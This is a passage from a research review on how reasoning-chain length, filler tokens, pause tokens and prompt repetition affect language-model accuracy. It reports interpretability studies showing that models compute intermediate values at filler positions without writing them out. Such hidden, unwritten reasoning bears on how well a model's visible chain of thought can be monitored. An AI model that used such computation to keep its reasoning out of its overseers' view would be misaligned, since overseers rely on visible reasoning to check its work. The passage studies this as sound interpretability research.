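One validator is a small statistical classifier that uses the graph and other features, including the relative length of the two texts. The other is a language model that judges whether the texts are equivalent. The classifier tends to reject wordy rewrites. On GSM8K, it accepted 28.8% of Qwen3-32B's concise versions and 12.9% of its wordy ones. The language model accepts wordy versions more often than concise ones.

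Each validator therefore leaves a different set of rewrites to compare. For Qwen3-30B on GSM8K, the wordy versions gained 2.1 points when the classifier validated the rewrites and lost 1.9 when the language model did. When Wang and Reid kept only the rewrites that both had accepted, the typical effect shrank by about half, and none of the clear effects changed direction. A researcher using only one validator could easily have reported a gain several times too large.

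#### What happens when every number is hidden

In a harsher test on four arithmetic benchmarks, Wang and Reid replaced every number in the chain with the same placeholder and had the models answer again. The advantage of the wordy versions grew by a median factor of 3.24. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points.

The result makes it unlikely that wordy chains help just by giving the model more numbers to copy. But with the numbers hidden, the two versions no longer contain the same information. The concise version of the baker's chain has lost nearly everything except the operators, while the wordy one still mentions trays, sales and bags. So the words carry useful information, but this isn't evidence that length helps when the information stays the same. The ratio is also rough, because the main experiment had already hidden numbers and the harsher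 test also changed how the models sampled their answers. Wang and Reid treat the comparison as a stress test, not as a measured effect size.

#### Padding a concise chain

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid kept the numbers visible and tested length more directly. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct solutions to GSM8K problems at four lengths, averaging from 19 to 285 words. They cut each version before its last calculation so that models couldn't copy the answer. They also padded the shortest version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Six models then answered about 1,100 questions in each condition.

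The 19-word chain produced most of the gain, raising accuracy over direct answers by 5 to 73 points, depending on the model. Padding it to about 119 words changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, and only Mistral-7B gained significantly. A version with 139 words of reasoning was more accurate than the padded one in every model, by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid intended the padded chain to match the longest version in length, but it came out much shorter, so the 139-word version is the fairer comparison.

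Extra wording did help some models considerably. Going from 19 words to 285 raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 33 points from a baseline of 48%, while Qwen3-30B, already at 97%, gained only 2. The longer text probably helps because it states what each number refers to. A weaker model given "48 − 30 = 18" may not infer that 18 is the number of rolls and that the question is about bags. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, however, the longest versions lowered accuracy by about 4 points in two of four models.

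Wang and Reid also compressed the models' own chains from about 300 words to about 27, keeping the same calculations, and found no measurable loss of accuracy on 300 problems. Jin and colleagues had reported that compression removed nearly all the benefit of a chain, but they had compressed the examples in the prompt, which changes how the model reasons about a new question. Compressing a finished chain keeps its results.

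The two studies by Wang and Reid are compatible if extra words help only until the text is clear. Their rewrites can be as terse as a row of equations, so extra words can make them clearer. A model's own short chains are usually ordinary prose and may already be clear enough.

### The inverted-U account

A different theory holds that each problem has a best chain length, so accuracy first rises with length and then falls. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this as a trade-off. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier and less likely to fail, but it also adds more places to make a mistake, and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

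In one experiment, researchers trained small GPT-2 models to add lists of numbers. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 has six additions. A model can do them in six steps of one addition each, writing 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28, or in two steps of three, writing only 10 and 28. A control token told the model how many additions to do per step. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. On problems with 24 additions, it was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The best number of steps was higher for harder problems and lower for models with more layers.

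A simple formula reproduces this pattern. Let T be the number of additions, N the number of steps, and M the largest number of additions the model can manage in one step. The constant C represents the hardest problem the training prepared the model for, and α is a constant that does not depend on N. The accuracy is

A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

The first factor in the square brackets is the probability that the model sets up the next step correctly. The second is the probability that it then calculates the result correctly, which rises as the steps get smaller. The model must do both correctly N times in a row.

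For the sum above, with T = 6, the model sets up each step correctly 95% of the time if M = 12, C = 120 and α = 1.

| Steps | Correct calculation, per step | Accuracy of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 49.6% |
| 6 | 91.7% | 43.6% |

The best choice here is two steps. In this formula the optimum is inversely proportional to M, so a model that could do twice as many additions at once would do best with half as many steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different theory and also predicts that the optimal length is shorter for more capable models.

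The decline on the right comes entirely from the 5% risk of error in setting up each step. Without that risk, accuracy would rise with every additional step. The formula also has no way for a model to recover from a mistake, so it leaves out steps that would make a chain both longer and more accurate by finding an earlier error. Wu and colleagues note that they do not model checking or backtracking separately but treat them as further ways to divide up a task.

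Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in full-sized models. On the hardest level of MATH, the source of MATH-500, the best length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for one with 72 billion. This experiment was much less controlled than the addition experiment. According to an appendix to the first version of the paper, the researchers varied length by using worked examples of three levels of complexity, so the model could also change its approach. They counted lines and divided by five, so the 14 and the 4 appear to be blocks of five lines rather than single steps. They also chose the best length after seeing the results, from only 60 chains per question. Choosing the best of several small groups exaggerates its advantage.

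The same-plan result limits how the inverted U can be interpreted. If every extra token risked an error, longer chains with the same plan should be clearly less accurate, but the other reasoning models lost only about half a point. In the addition experiment, a longer chain has more separate calculations and intermediate values, so the curve describes how finely to divide the work and provides little evidence about how many words to use for each part. Wang and Reid's pairs on GSM8K perform the same operations, so they neither confirm nor contradict the curve. On MATH-500, their judge compared only the overall plan, so some pairs may have divided the work differently.

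The later paper *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the curve only on some questions. It tested three Qwen3 models and measured each chain's length relative to the average correct chain for the same question. On questions that a model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near that average. On easier and harder questions, accuracy was nearly flat. Some flatness is inevitable, because accuracy can't vary much on questions that a model almost always gets right or wrong. The peak doesn't show that length caused the differences in accuracy, because the comparison did not hold the plan fixed. When the researchers rewarded models for longer chains during training, the chains grew, but later increases tended to coincide with more repetition.

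### How unequally tokens contribute

Which tokens a chain keeps seems to matter a great deal, which suggests that chains do more than supply extra tokens. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) uses two measures to rank tokens by their effect inside the model. The first removes a token's internal contribution from the full chain and records how much the computation of the answer changes. Keeping the tokens that ranked highest on this measure worked better than keeping the same number at random or by position. The second uses activation patching to copy a token's hidden states into a run without a chain. Copying the tokens that ranked highest on this measure restored much of the information about the answer, while copying random tokens did not.

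Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use a signal that is easier to compute, the probability the model assigned to each token relative to the rest of its response. They treat stretches of relatively probable tokens as the core of the chain and the rest as redundant. In one chain, an early "wait" scored above average and led to a useful correction. A later "wait" scored far below average, reopened a step the model had already confirmed and led to about 700 wasted tokens. One chain can't establish a general rule, and probability is an imperfect guide to usefulness, since a sentence that repeats the question is highly predictable but may add nothing.

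Zeng and colleagues then trained models to favour core tokens and cut redundant ones in overlong chains. With one version of the method, Qwen-8B's average chain on four mathematics benchmarks shrank from 6,252 tokens to 2,313, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. A smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, lost about 4 points of accuracy. Qwen-8B's gain may come partly from the test's 8,192-token limit on responses. The original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME problems, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. The training may also have changed how the model approached problems, not just how many tokens it used.

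A reader may not be able to tell which steps in a chain matter. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that some steps were crucial to the final answer and others could be removed. A model's hidden states held more information than the text about which steps were crucial, even before the model had written later steps.

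## Do tokens without content raise accuracy?

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, contain no information about the problem. If the token-count explanation is right, placing them between a question and its answer should raise accuracy. It did not do so in most language models from 2023. Several newer models do become more accurate with filler tokens, but by much less than with a written reasoning chain.

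### Early tests with dots

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 reasoning chains for each question, then had the model answer with filler in place of the chain. Each filler token was a space followed by three dots, and the number of tokens ranged from zero to the length of the longest chain, in steps of five.

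Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets. It fell slightly on two of them when the filler was long, perhaps because the training data contained no rows of dots that long.

This evidence is limited because a real chain hardly helped on most of these questions either. The only large gain for the dots to reproduce was on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where a real chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven sets, its effect ranged from −4.7 to +4.4 points.

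In the post *LLMs Are (Mostly) Not Helped by Filler Tokens*, Sachan (2023) had models write a meaningless sequence such as "a b c d e" before answering. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not become more accurate. GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks, including GSM8K, but not at all on others. One reader suggested that the cause might be the odd text rather than extra computation, because such text might push a model out of habits learned in its chat-assistant training, some of which might hurt its mathematics.

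### Training small models to use dots

A model might gain nothing from dots because dots can't help, or because it never learned to use them. To find out which, Pfau and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on problems that suit parallel work. One of these is 3SUM, in which the input is a list of digit pairs such as

A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

The model must decide whether any three items add up to zero in both positions, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here B, C and D do, because their first digits and their second digits each add up to 10. One method is to add every pair of items and then look for a third item that makes both totals end in zero. For example, C and D give 35, and adding B makes both totals end in zero. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the model could work out each one at a different dot.

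Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained chains that listed the pair sums. On lists of 12 items, the trained model was right every time with dots. A model trained to answer directly was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, although it trained for five times as many steps. On lists of six items, models learned the task with or without dots.

Dots helped only when models were trained on the right kind of examples. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than direct answers. They also trained models on instance-adaptive chains, which checked the first digits of three items and went on to the second digits only if the first ones added up to zero. In eight of nine runs, these models gained nothing from dots, and in the ninth the model barely used them.

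Pfau and colleagues thought that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, because most written reasoning is instance-adaptive too. They thought later models might benefit if ordinary text contains enough parallel reasoning to learn from.

### Pause tokens

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text with special filler tokens, called pause tokens, inserted at random to make up about a tenth of each sequence. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer. They trained the model to predict only the ordinary tokens, not the pauses.

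The model trained with pauses outperformed one trained without them on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. The reported results use whichever number of pauses worked better on each task, which slightly inflates the gains.

Pauses worked best when the model was trained with them from the start. Adding them only during fine-tuning produced smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Giving plain dots to a model trained in the usual way did not change its accuracy, which matches the tests by Lanham and colleagues. More pauses were not always better, and on GSM8K the gain from 10 pauses disappeared with 50.

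Most of the gains from training with pauses seem to require pauses before the answer. To check whether the training alone helps, Goyal and colleagues pretrained a model with pauses, then fine-tuned and tested it without them. It clearly beat the standard model on only two tasks.

In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, changing where the pauses went but not how many there were. Pauses between the question and the response lowered the model's average score on five benchmarks from 51.4% to 50.5%, while pauses at the ends of reasoning steps raised it to 53.9%. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to how pauses alter learning, partly by making the model overwrite less of what it already knows. A gain from training with pauses therefore doesn't prove that the model computes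 anything useful while it reads them.

### Filler in models without special training

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* accuracy gains in large models with no special training with filler. The main test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. Better-known collections were unsuitable because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of their problems without a chain and did no worse on the harder ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

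Each prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply immediately with a number. A line of filler after the problem counted from 1 to a fixed number. For Claude models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not reason in writing first. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% when the filler counted to 300.

#### The paired test

To test whether the gain of 5.8 points on 907 problems could be luck, Greenblatt gave the model the same problems both times and used a paired t-test, which looks at the change on each problem. Most problems are easy enough to get right both times or hard enough to get wrong both times, so they add no noise to the comparison. This makes the test more sensitive than comparing scores from different sets of problems, where a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 75 tries.

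If filler had no effect, the probability of such a gap would be about 1 in 2.4 million under the paired test. This probability implies that only about 110 answers changed, roughly 80 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong.

#### How much filler, and what kind

Greenblatt also varied the amount of filler and ran the same test on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The table shows Opus 4.5's accuracy.

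| Filler counts up to | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | Not tested |

Counting to 30 raised accuracy on competition problems about two-thirds as much as counting to 300 did. Beyond 300, accuracy hardly changed on these problems and fell on arithmetic. The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems, which was 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum (mock-Latin dummy text).

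Results for other models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.7 points on the competition problems, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.2 points on the competition problems but dropped from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic. Both problem sets involve a lot of calculation, and Greenblatt notes that even in the word problems, filler may help only with the arithmetic.

#### Changing the description of the filler

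The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. That statement alone might have raised accuracy by suggesting that the answer mattered. Greenblatt tested this possibility on Opus 4.5 after a reader raised it.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Describes the filler as extra space, then includes it | 51.1% |
| Includes the filler without describing it | 50.4% |
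| Describes the filler as "distractor tokens", then includes it | 51.1% |
| Promises filler but includes none | 45.8% |

Accuracy rose only when the filler was present, and its description made almost no difference.

### Repeating the problem

Greenblatt found that repeating the problem helped Opus 4.5 about as much as filler. Its accuracy was 51.2% with five copies of the problem in the prompt. Repetition also helped some models that gained little from filler. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 35.8% with five copies, but only to 32.7% with filler, a difference that could be due to chance.

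A second copy of the problem does have content, though. When a model first reads a problem, it processes the early words without using the later ones, because attention covers only earlier tokens. In the baker's problem, the model processes "4 trays of 12 rolls" before it reaches the question about bags. When it processes those words again in the second copy, it can use the question from the first.

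*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) separated the effect of repeating a prompt from the effect of lengthening it. Repeating the prompt once significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened it in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gains from repetition are weak evidence that tokens help regardless of content. However, the seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were older than Opus 4.5 and may have been unable to use filler.

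### A comparison of thirteen models

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens long. The table gives accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points with filler.

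| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
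| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |

The gains for Opus 4.5 are too large to be chance, but many of the smaller changes may be chance. The paper reports margins of about 1.5 points for most scores as 95% confidence intervals. For 1,000 problems, 1.5 points is one standard error, and the 95% interval is about twice as wide. A change of 3 or 4 points is therefore weak evidence unless a paired test supports it.

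The stars mark models whose developers don't let users write the start of a reply, so these models could still reason in writing before answering. Baherwani and colleagues discarded replies that did this, but the problems that remain may be easier than average. When they asked Opus 4.6 to write the filler itself, it reasoned in about 90% of its replies, so its 30-point gain is based on the few that were left, which are probably unrepresentative. Opus 4.5 had the same problem when they only discarded replies. Starting its replies with "Answer:" fixed this and lowered its arithmetic score with filler from 67.4% to 57.0%.

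#### Type of filler, task and examples

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, fruits and US states, on Qwen3-235B and found that the effect depended on the task. Every kind helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, and none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, the effect also depended on the kind of filler and the number of solved examples in the prompt. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when there were ten. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with them.

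Filler can also change how a model behaves. Given ten examples, a locally run copy of Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right. With a list of animals as filler, it got none right, because it wrote very long replies instead of short answers. We can learn little about computation from this drop, and a change in behaviour that raised accuracy could be mistaken for a gain from extra computation.

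The position of the filler is evidence against a purely behavioural explanation for Opus 4.5. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Placing the same words before the question raised multiplication accuracy by only 1.6 points and lowered arithmetic accuracy by 1.6. If filler helped only by disrupting the model's habits, it should help in either position, but the model can use filler to work on the question only if the filler comes after it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which looks for partial results inside models as they read filler, also found no gain from filler placed before the question.

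Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers gave the model strong preferences for certain kinds of filler. But when the model was tested, neither this nor supervised fine-tuning had produced a lasting advantage over answering without filler.

### How filler compares with a real chain

A useful measure is the share of a chain's gain that filler reproduces on the same problems:

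share = (accuracy with filler − accuracy of direct answers) ÷ (accuracy with the chain − accuracy of direct answers)

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason for 12,000 tokens. Reasoning raised accuracy by 45.4 points, while filler tokens raised it by 5.8, about 13% as much.

| Model and task | Direct | Filler | Chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant model of Lanham and colleagues, AQuA | 28% | No gain | 43% | None |
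| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% | 13% |
| Small Llama trained by Pfau and colleagues, 3SUM with 12 items | 66% | 100% | 100% | All |

Length doesn't explain the gap, even though the chain for Opus 4.5 could be much longer than a count to 300. Counting to 3,000 takes thousands of tokens, yet accuracy was 50.2%, slightly lower than when counting to 300.

These results rule out the simplest token-count explanation, in which any token helps and more tokens help more. The benefit levels off after a few hundred tokens, and many models don't benefit at all. But in some models, extra tokens after the question do raise accuracy, even though they are the same for every problem, which supports a weaker version of the explanation. If the tokens of a real chain also help in this way, they might account for about an eighth of the chain's accuracy gain on Greenblatt's problems.

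That fraction could be higher for a model with the right training, since the small Llama model needed no meaningful tokens once it had learned to use dots. But training may not help as much on problems where each step depends on the previous result, because filler adds no sequential steps, and 3SUM splits into independent sums.

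## What does a model compute while it reads filler tokens?

In at least two large models, the hidden states at filler tokens hold intermediate values that appear nowhere in the text, and replacing those states can change the answer. These models use the filler positions to work on the question. This doesn't explain every gain from filler, because a third model improved with filler on one task even when the filler positions could not attend to the question.

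### Four tasks with known intermediate values

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose hidden states outsiders can inspect. One question was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" To answer it, the model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. Each prompt contained five solved examples, the question, a row of filler tokens and the word "Answer:", so the model could not write down 74 or 6 before answering.

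The table shows accuracy with and without filler on this task and three others. The experimenters knew the intermediate values for all four tasks in advance, so they could search the hidden states for them.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
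| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received slightly easier equations, because its accuracy on the original ones was low.

DeepSeek V3's 3-point gain on the tungsten task is the net result of many changes in both directions. When the filler was a count, 135 of 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. The reported significance level implies that roughly 80 changed from right to wrong, so filler also disrupts some calculations that the model would otherwise complete. Accuracy also depends on the form of the filler. On the one-fact task, it was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with dots or ordered sequences.

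The experimenters supplied the filler in these tests, but a model can also write its own. Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, solved 28.7% of the equations without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25.

### From the question to the dots to the answer

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. The position that produces the answer attends mostly to the instructions and the solved examples. Without filler, the question's share of attention peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40 of about 60. With filler, the question's share at that layer falls to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13% when it is ten dots long and 18% when it is a hundred.

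The dots give 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Information can therefore travel from the question to the dots and then to the answer. Attention weights don't show what the dots contain or whether the answer depends on it, so the researchers had to find that out too.

### Where 74, 6 and 80 appear

In the form given by *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the logit lens turns a hidden state h into the token probabilities

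p = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Brauer and colleagues kept only the number tokens and checked whether the most probable one was exactly the value they were looking for.

They did this at every layer and position for 1,000 two-fact questions with ten dots. DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of them correctly. The table shows where each value was easiest to find in those 244 runs.

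| Value | In the tungsten example | Clearest position | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 74 | The label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | 6 | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first number appears near the start of the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the model answers. Without filler, the sum still appears at the answer position, but the two numbers are faint and not spread out in this way.

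When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing. Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because the last layers at the answer position nearly match the model's output, which in these runs is not the correct sum. But the sum was also rarer at the filler positions, where it was among the two strongest numbers in 2.0% of wrong runs and 21.7% of correct ones. The model had apparently recalled 74 and 6 but failed to add them. Questions about capital cities sometimes failed at an earlier step, since the city's name was harder to find in wrong runs than in correct ones.

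The experimenters ran these tests on compressed copies of the models. A less compressed copy of DeepSeek V3 gave much the same results, as did a different kind of lens. The lens can only find values that resemble a token in the vocabulary. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may also overwrite the token that ranks highest at an earlier layer.

### Swapping filler states between questions

To test whether the answer depends on these values, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching. At each position, the model stores vectors that later positions read through attention. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on two questions, a donor and a target, and replaced the target's stored vectors at the filler positions with the donor's. They left the rest of the target's prompt unchanged.

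Suppose the target question is tungsten plus carbon (80) and the donor question is iron plus carbon (32). If the dots only give the model extra time, which question they came from should make no difference. If they carry a value that the answer depends on, taking them from the donor should make 32 more likely.

The donor's answer did become much more likely. The table gives its rank among all possible next tokens, where rank 1 is the most likely token.

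| What differs between the questions | Dots | Pairs | Rank before | Rank after | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, in one fact plus a number | 100 | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| The middle variable, in equations | 100 | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
| The first of two facts | 50 | 405 | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |
| The second of two facts | 50 | 436 | 90 | 32 | 2.8% |

The swap rarely changed the target's answer to the donor's. On the equations, it changed the answer in about 35% of pairs, but usually to a number that was wrong for both questions. The target's question is still in the prompt, so the answer position can attend to it directly and may receive two conflicting results.

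Swapping has most of its effect at the positions where the lens shows the number. For the first of two facts, the lens often showed the number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Swapping only those 12 raised the donor's answer by 65 ranks, compared with 70 for swapping the whole filler. Swapping the other 41 raised it by 12 ranks and never produced a complete switch.

These swaps are strong evidence that the filler states carry information about the particular question and that the model uses it. They are weaker evidence about the form of that information. A state taken from the donor might carry the word "iron", and the model could look up the number 26 afterwards. The swaps also don't measure how much of the accuracy gain comes from the values at the dots. The model might recall 74 at the dots on questions it would have answered correctly without filler.

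### Finding the values without knowing them

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the values without using the correct ones as a guide. They applied the lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers, subtracted each token's average probability across questions, and added up what remained. This produced a list of 50 tokens for each question. For a question about neptunium and boron, the list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93" and "5".

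On correctly answered two-fact questions, both numbers were the top two on DeepSeek V3's list 35% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed both numbers correctly 82% of the time after reading the whole list, but some of this improvement comes from Sonnet's own knowledge. Its success fell to 36% when every word was removed from the lists. When the two correct numbers were replaced by random ones, Sonnet still found both 39% of the time, presumably by working them out from the element names. The paper concludes that Sonnet chooses among numbers already on the list, but the 39% result suggests that it also infers some of them.

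The equations avoid the problem because their variables have meaningless names. The middle variable's value was among the top two numbers on 82% of the lists, and Sonnet's help added almost nothing.

### How the layout differs from a written chain

The equations also allow a comparison between filler and a written chain. In the example above, the values follow one another like this:

50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129

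Brauer and colleagues compared 500 DeepSeek V3 runs in each of three conditions. Without filler, the values form one after another at the answer position, early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, the values form in the same order from lower to higher layers but are spread across the dots. With a written chain, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

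While reading the dots, the model mostly holds values it has to calculate. In correct runs, the middle variable (79 in the example) was among the five strongest numbers 95% of the time, and the next product (158) 86% of the time. The starting value (50), which the model can read in the question, was among them only 22% of the time.

This layout fits the theory that filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. The example's four dependent operations fit within the layers of one pass, so filler can help even though the task is serial. Spreading the values out may make them easier to keep apart. However, the comparison is only visual and covers a single task, so it doesn't establish that the model uses a different method when it writes.

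The finding also makes token count and intermediate values harder to separate as explanations. In the baker's problem, the hidden states at the dots could hold both 48 and 18, so a row of dots might work even though the intermediate-value explanation seemed to predict that it would fail. If the dots did work, the extra tokens might have helped by giving the model somewhere to compute those values. A gain from dots is therefore evidence that the model doesn't have to write intermediate values down, but it isn't evidence that the model can do without them.

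Writing a value out still has an advantage, because the model can use a written 79 from its first layer. If the 79 instead forms at layer 50 while the model processes a dot, only the layers above 50 can use it.

### Why animal names work better than Fibonacci numbers

Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B as it counted the variables in short pieces of code. A list of animals raised its accuracy on this task much more than a list of Fibonacci numbers did, although both contained about 100 tokens. To find out where the difference arises, the researchers copied hidden states from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers. They patched the whole filler at one layer at a time and measured how much of the gap closed:

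recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) ÷ (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy)

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Patches in the first third of the layers closed nearly the whole gap, while patches at layer 70 and above closed none of it. Patching a single position had no useful effect. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty animal tokens followed by 50 Fibonacci tokens worked almost as well as animal tokens alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci tokens alone.

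The early layers don't need to contain any part of the solution. Baherwani and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state across the filler. At layer 0 the probes scored 20%, which is chance, yet patching that layer recovered 95% of the gap. The patch must have transferred mainly the identity of the filler words, and the layers above then did the remaining computation. By layer 75, the probe reached 70.0% with animal names, compared with 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. Information about the answer builds up at the animal names, but a probe can't show that the model uses it.

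These experiments explain a difference between two kinds of filler, but not the whole gain from filler. The results fit the idea that the model calculates at the filler positions and that some words disturb this calculation less than others. They fit equally well with the idea that animal names put the model into a state that happens to suit the task.

### A gain without access to the question

The strongest evidence against question-specific computation comes from a multiplication experiment. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplications with no solved examples. Adding counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then blocked the filler positions from attending to the question or anything else before them, while the answer position could still attend to the question. Accuracy was 60.7%, so almost all of the gain remained.

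A model can't use filler tokens to multiply two numbers that those tokens have no access to. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because a second set of runs repeated it from a lower baseline, with a gain of 7 points when the filler was blocked from accessing the numbers and 5 points when it was not. The probability of the correct answer also rose by a similar amount in both conditions.

The count may have raised accuracy by making the model more likely to answer in a suitable way. Solved examples may have had the same effect. In the same experiments, ten solved examples without filler raised accuracy to 70.3%, and adding the count to them brought no further gain. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that changes in attention or position could also explain the gain. With their other masks, which blocked one part of the prompt at a time, they found no single route that carried it.

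### Attention, position and answering mode

Extra tokens can change a model's calculations without taking part in them. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted rows of slashes before the question, where filler can't work on it at all. Six models with up to 32 billion parameters then wrote ordinary solutions, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the slashes take a little attention away from every other token. The effect on the output of the first attention layer is roughly

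new output = λ × old output + constant shift

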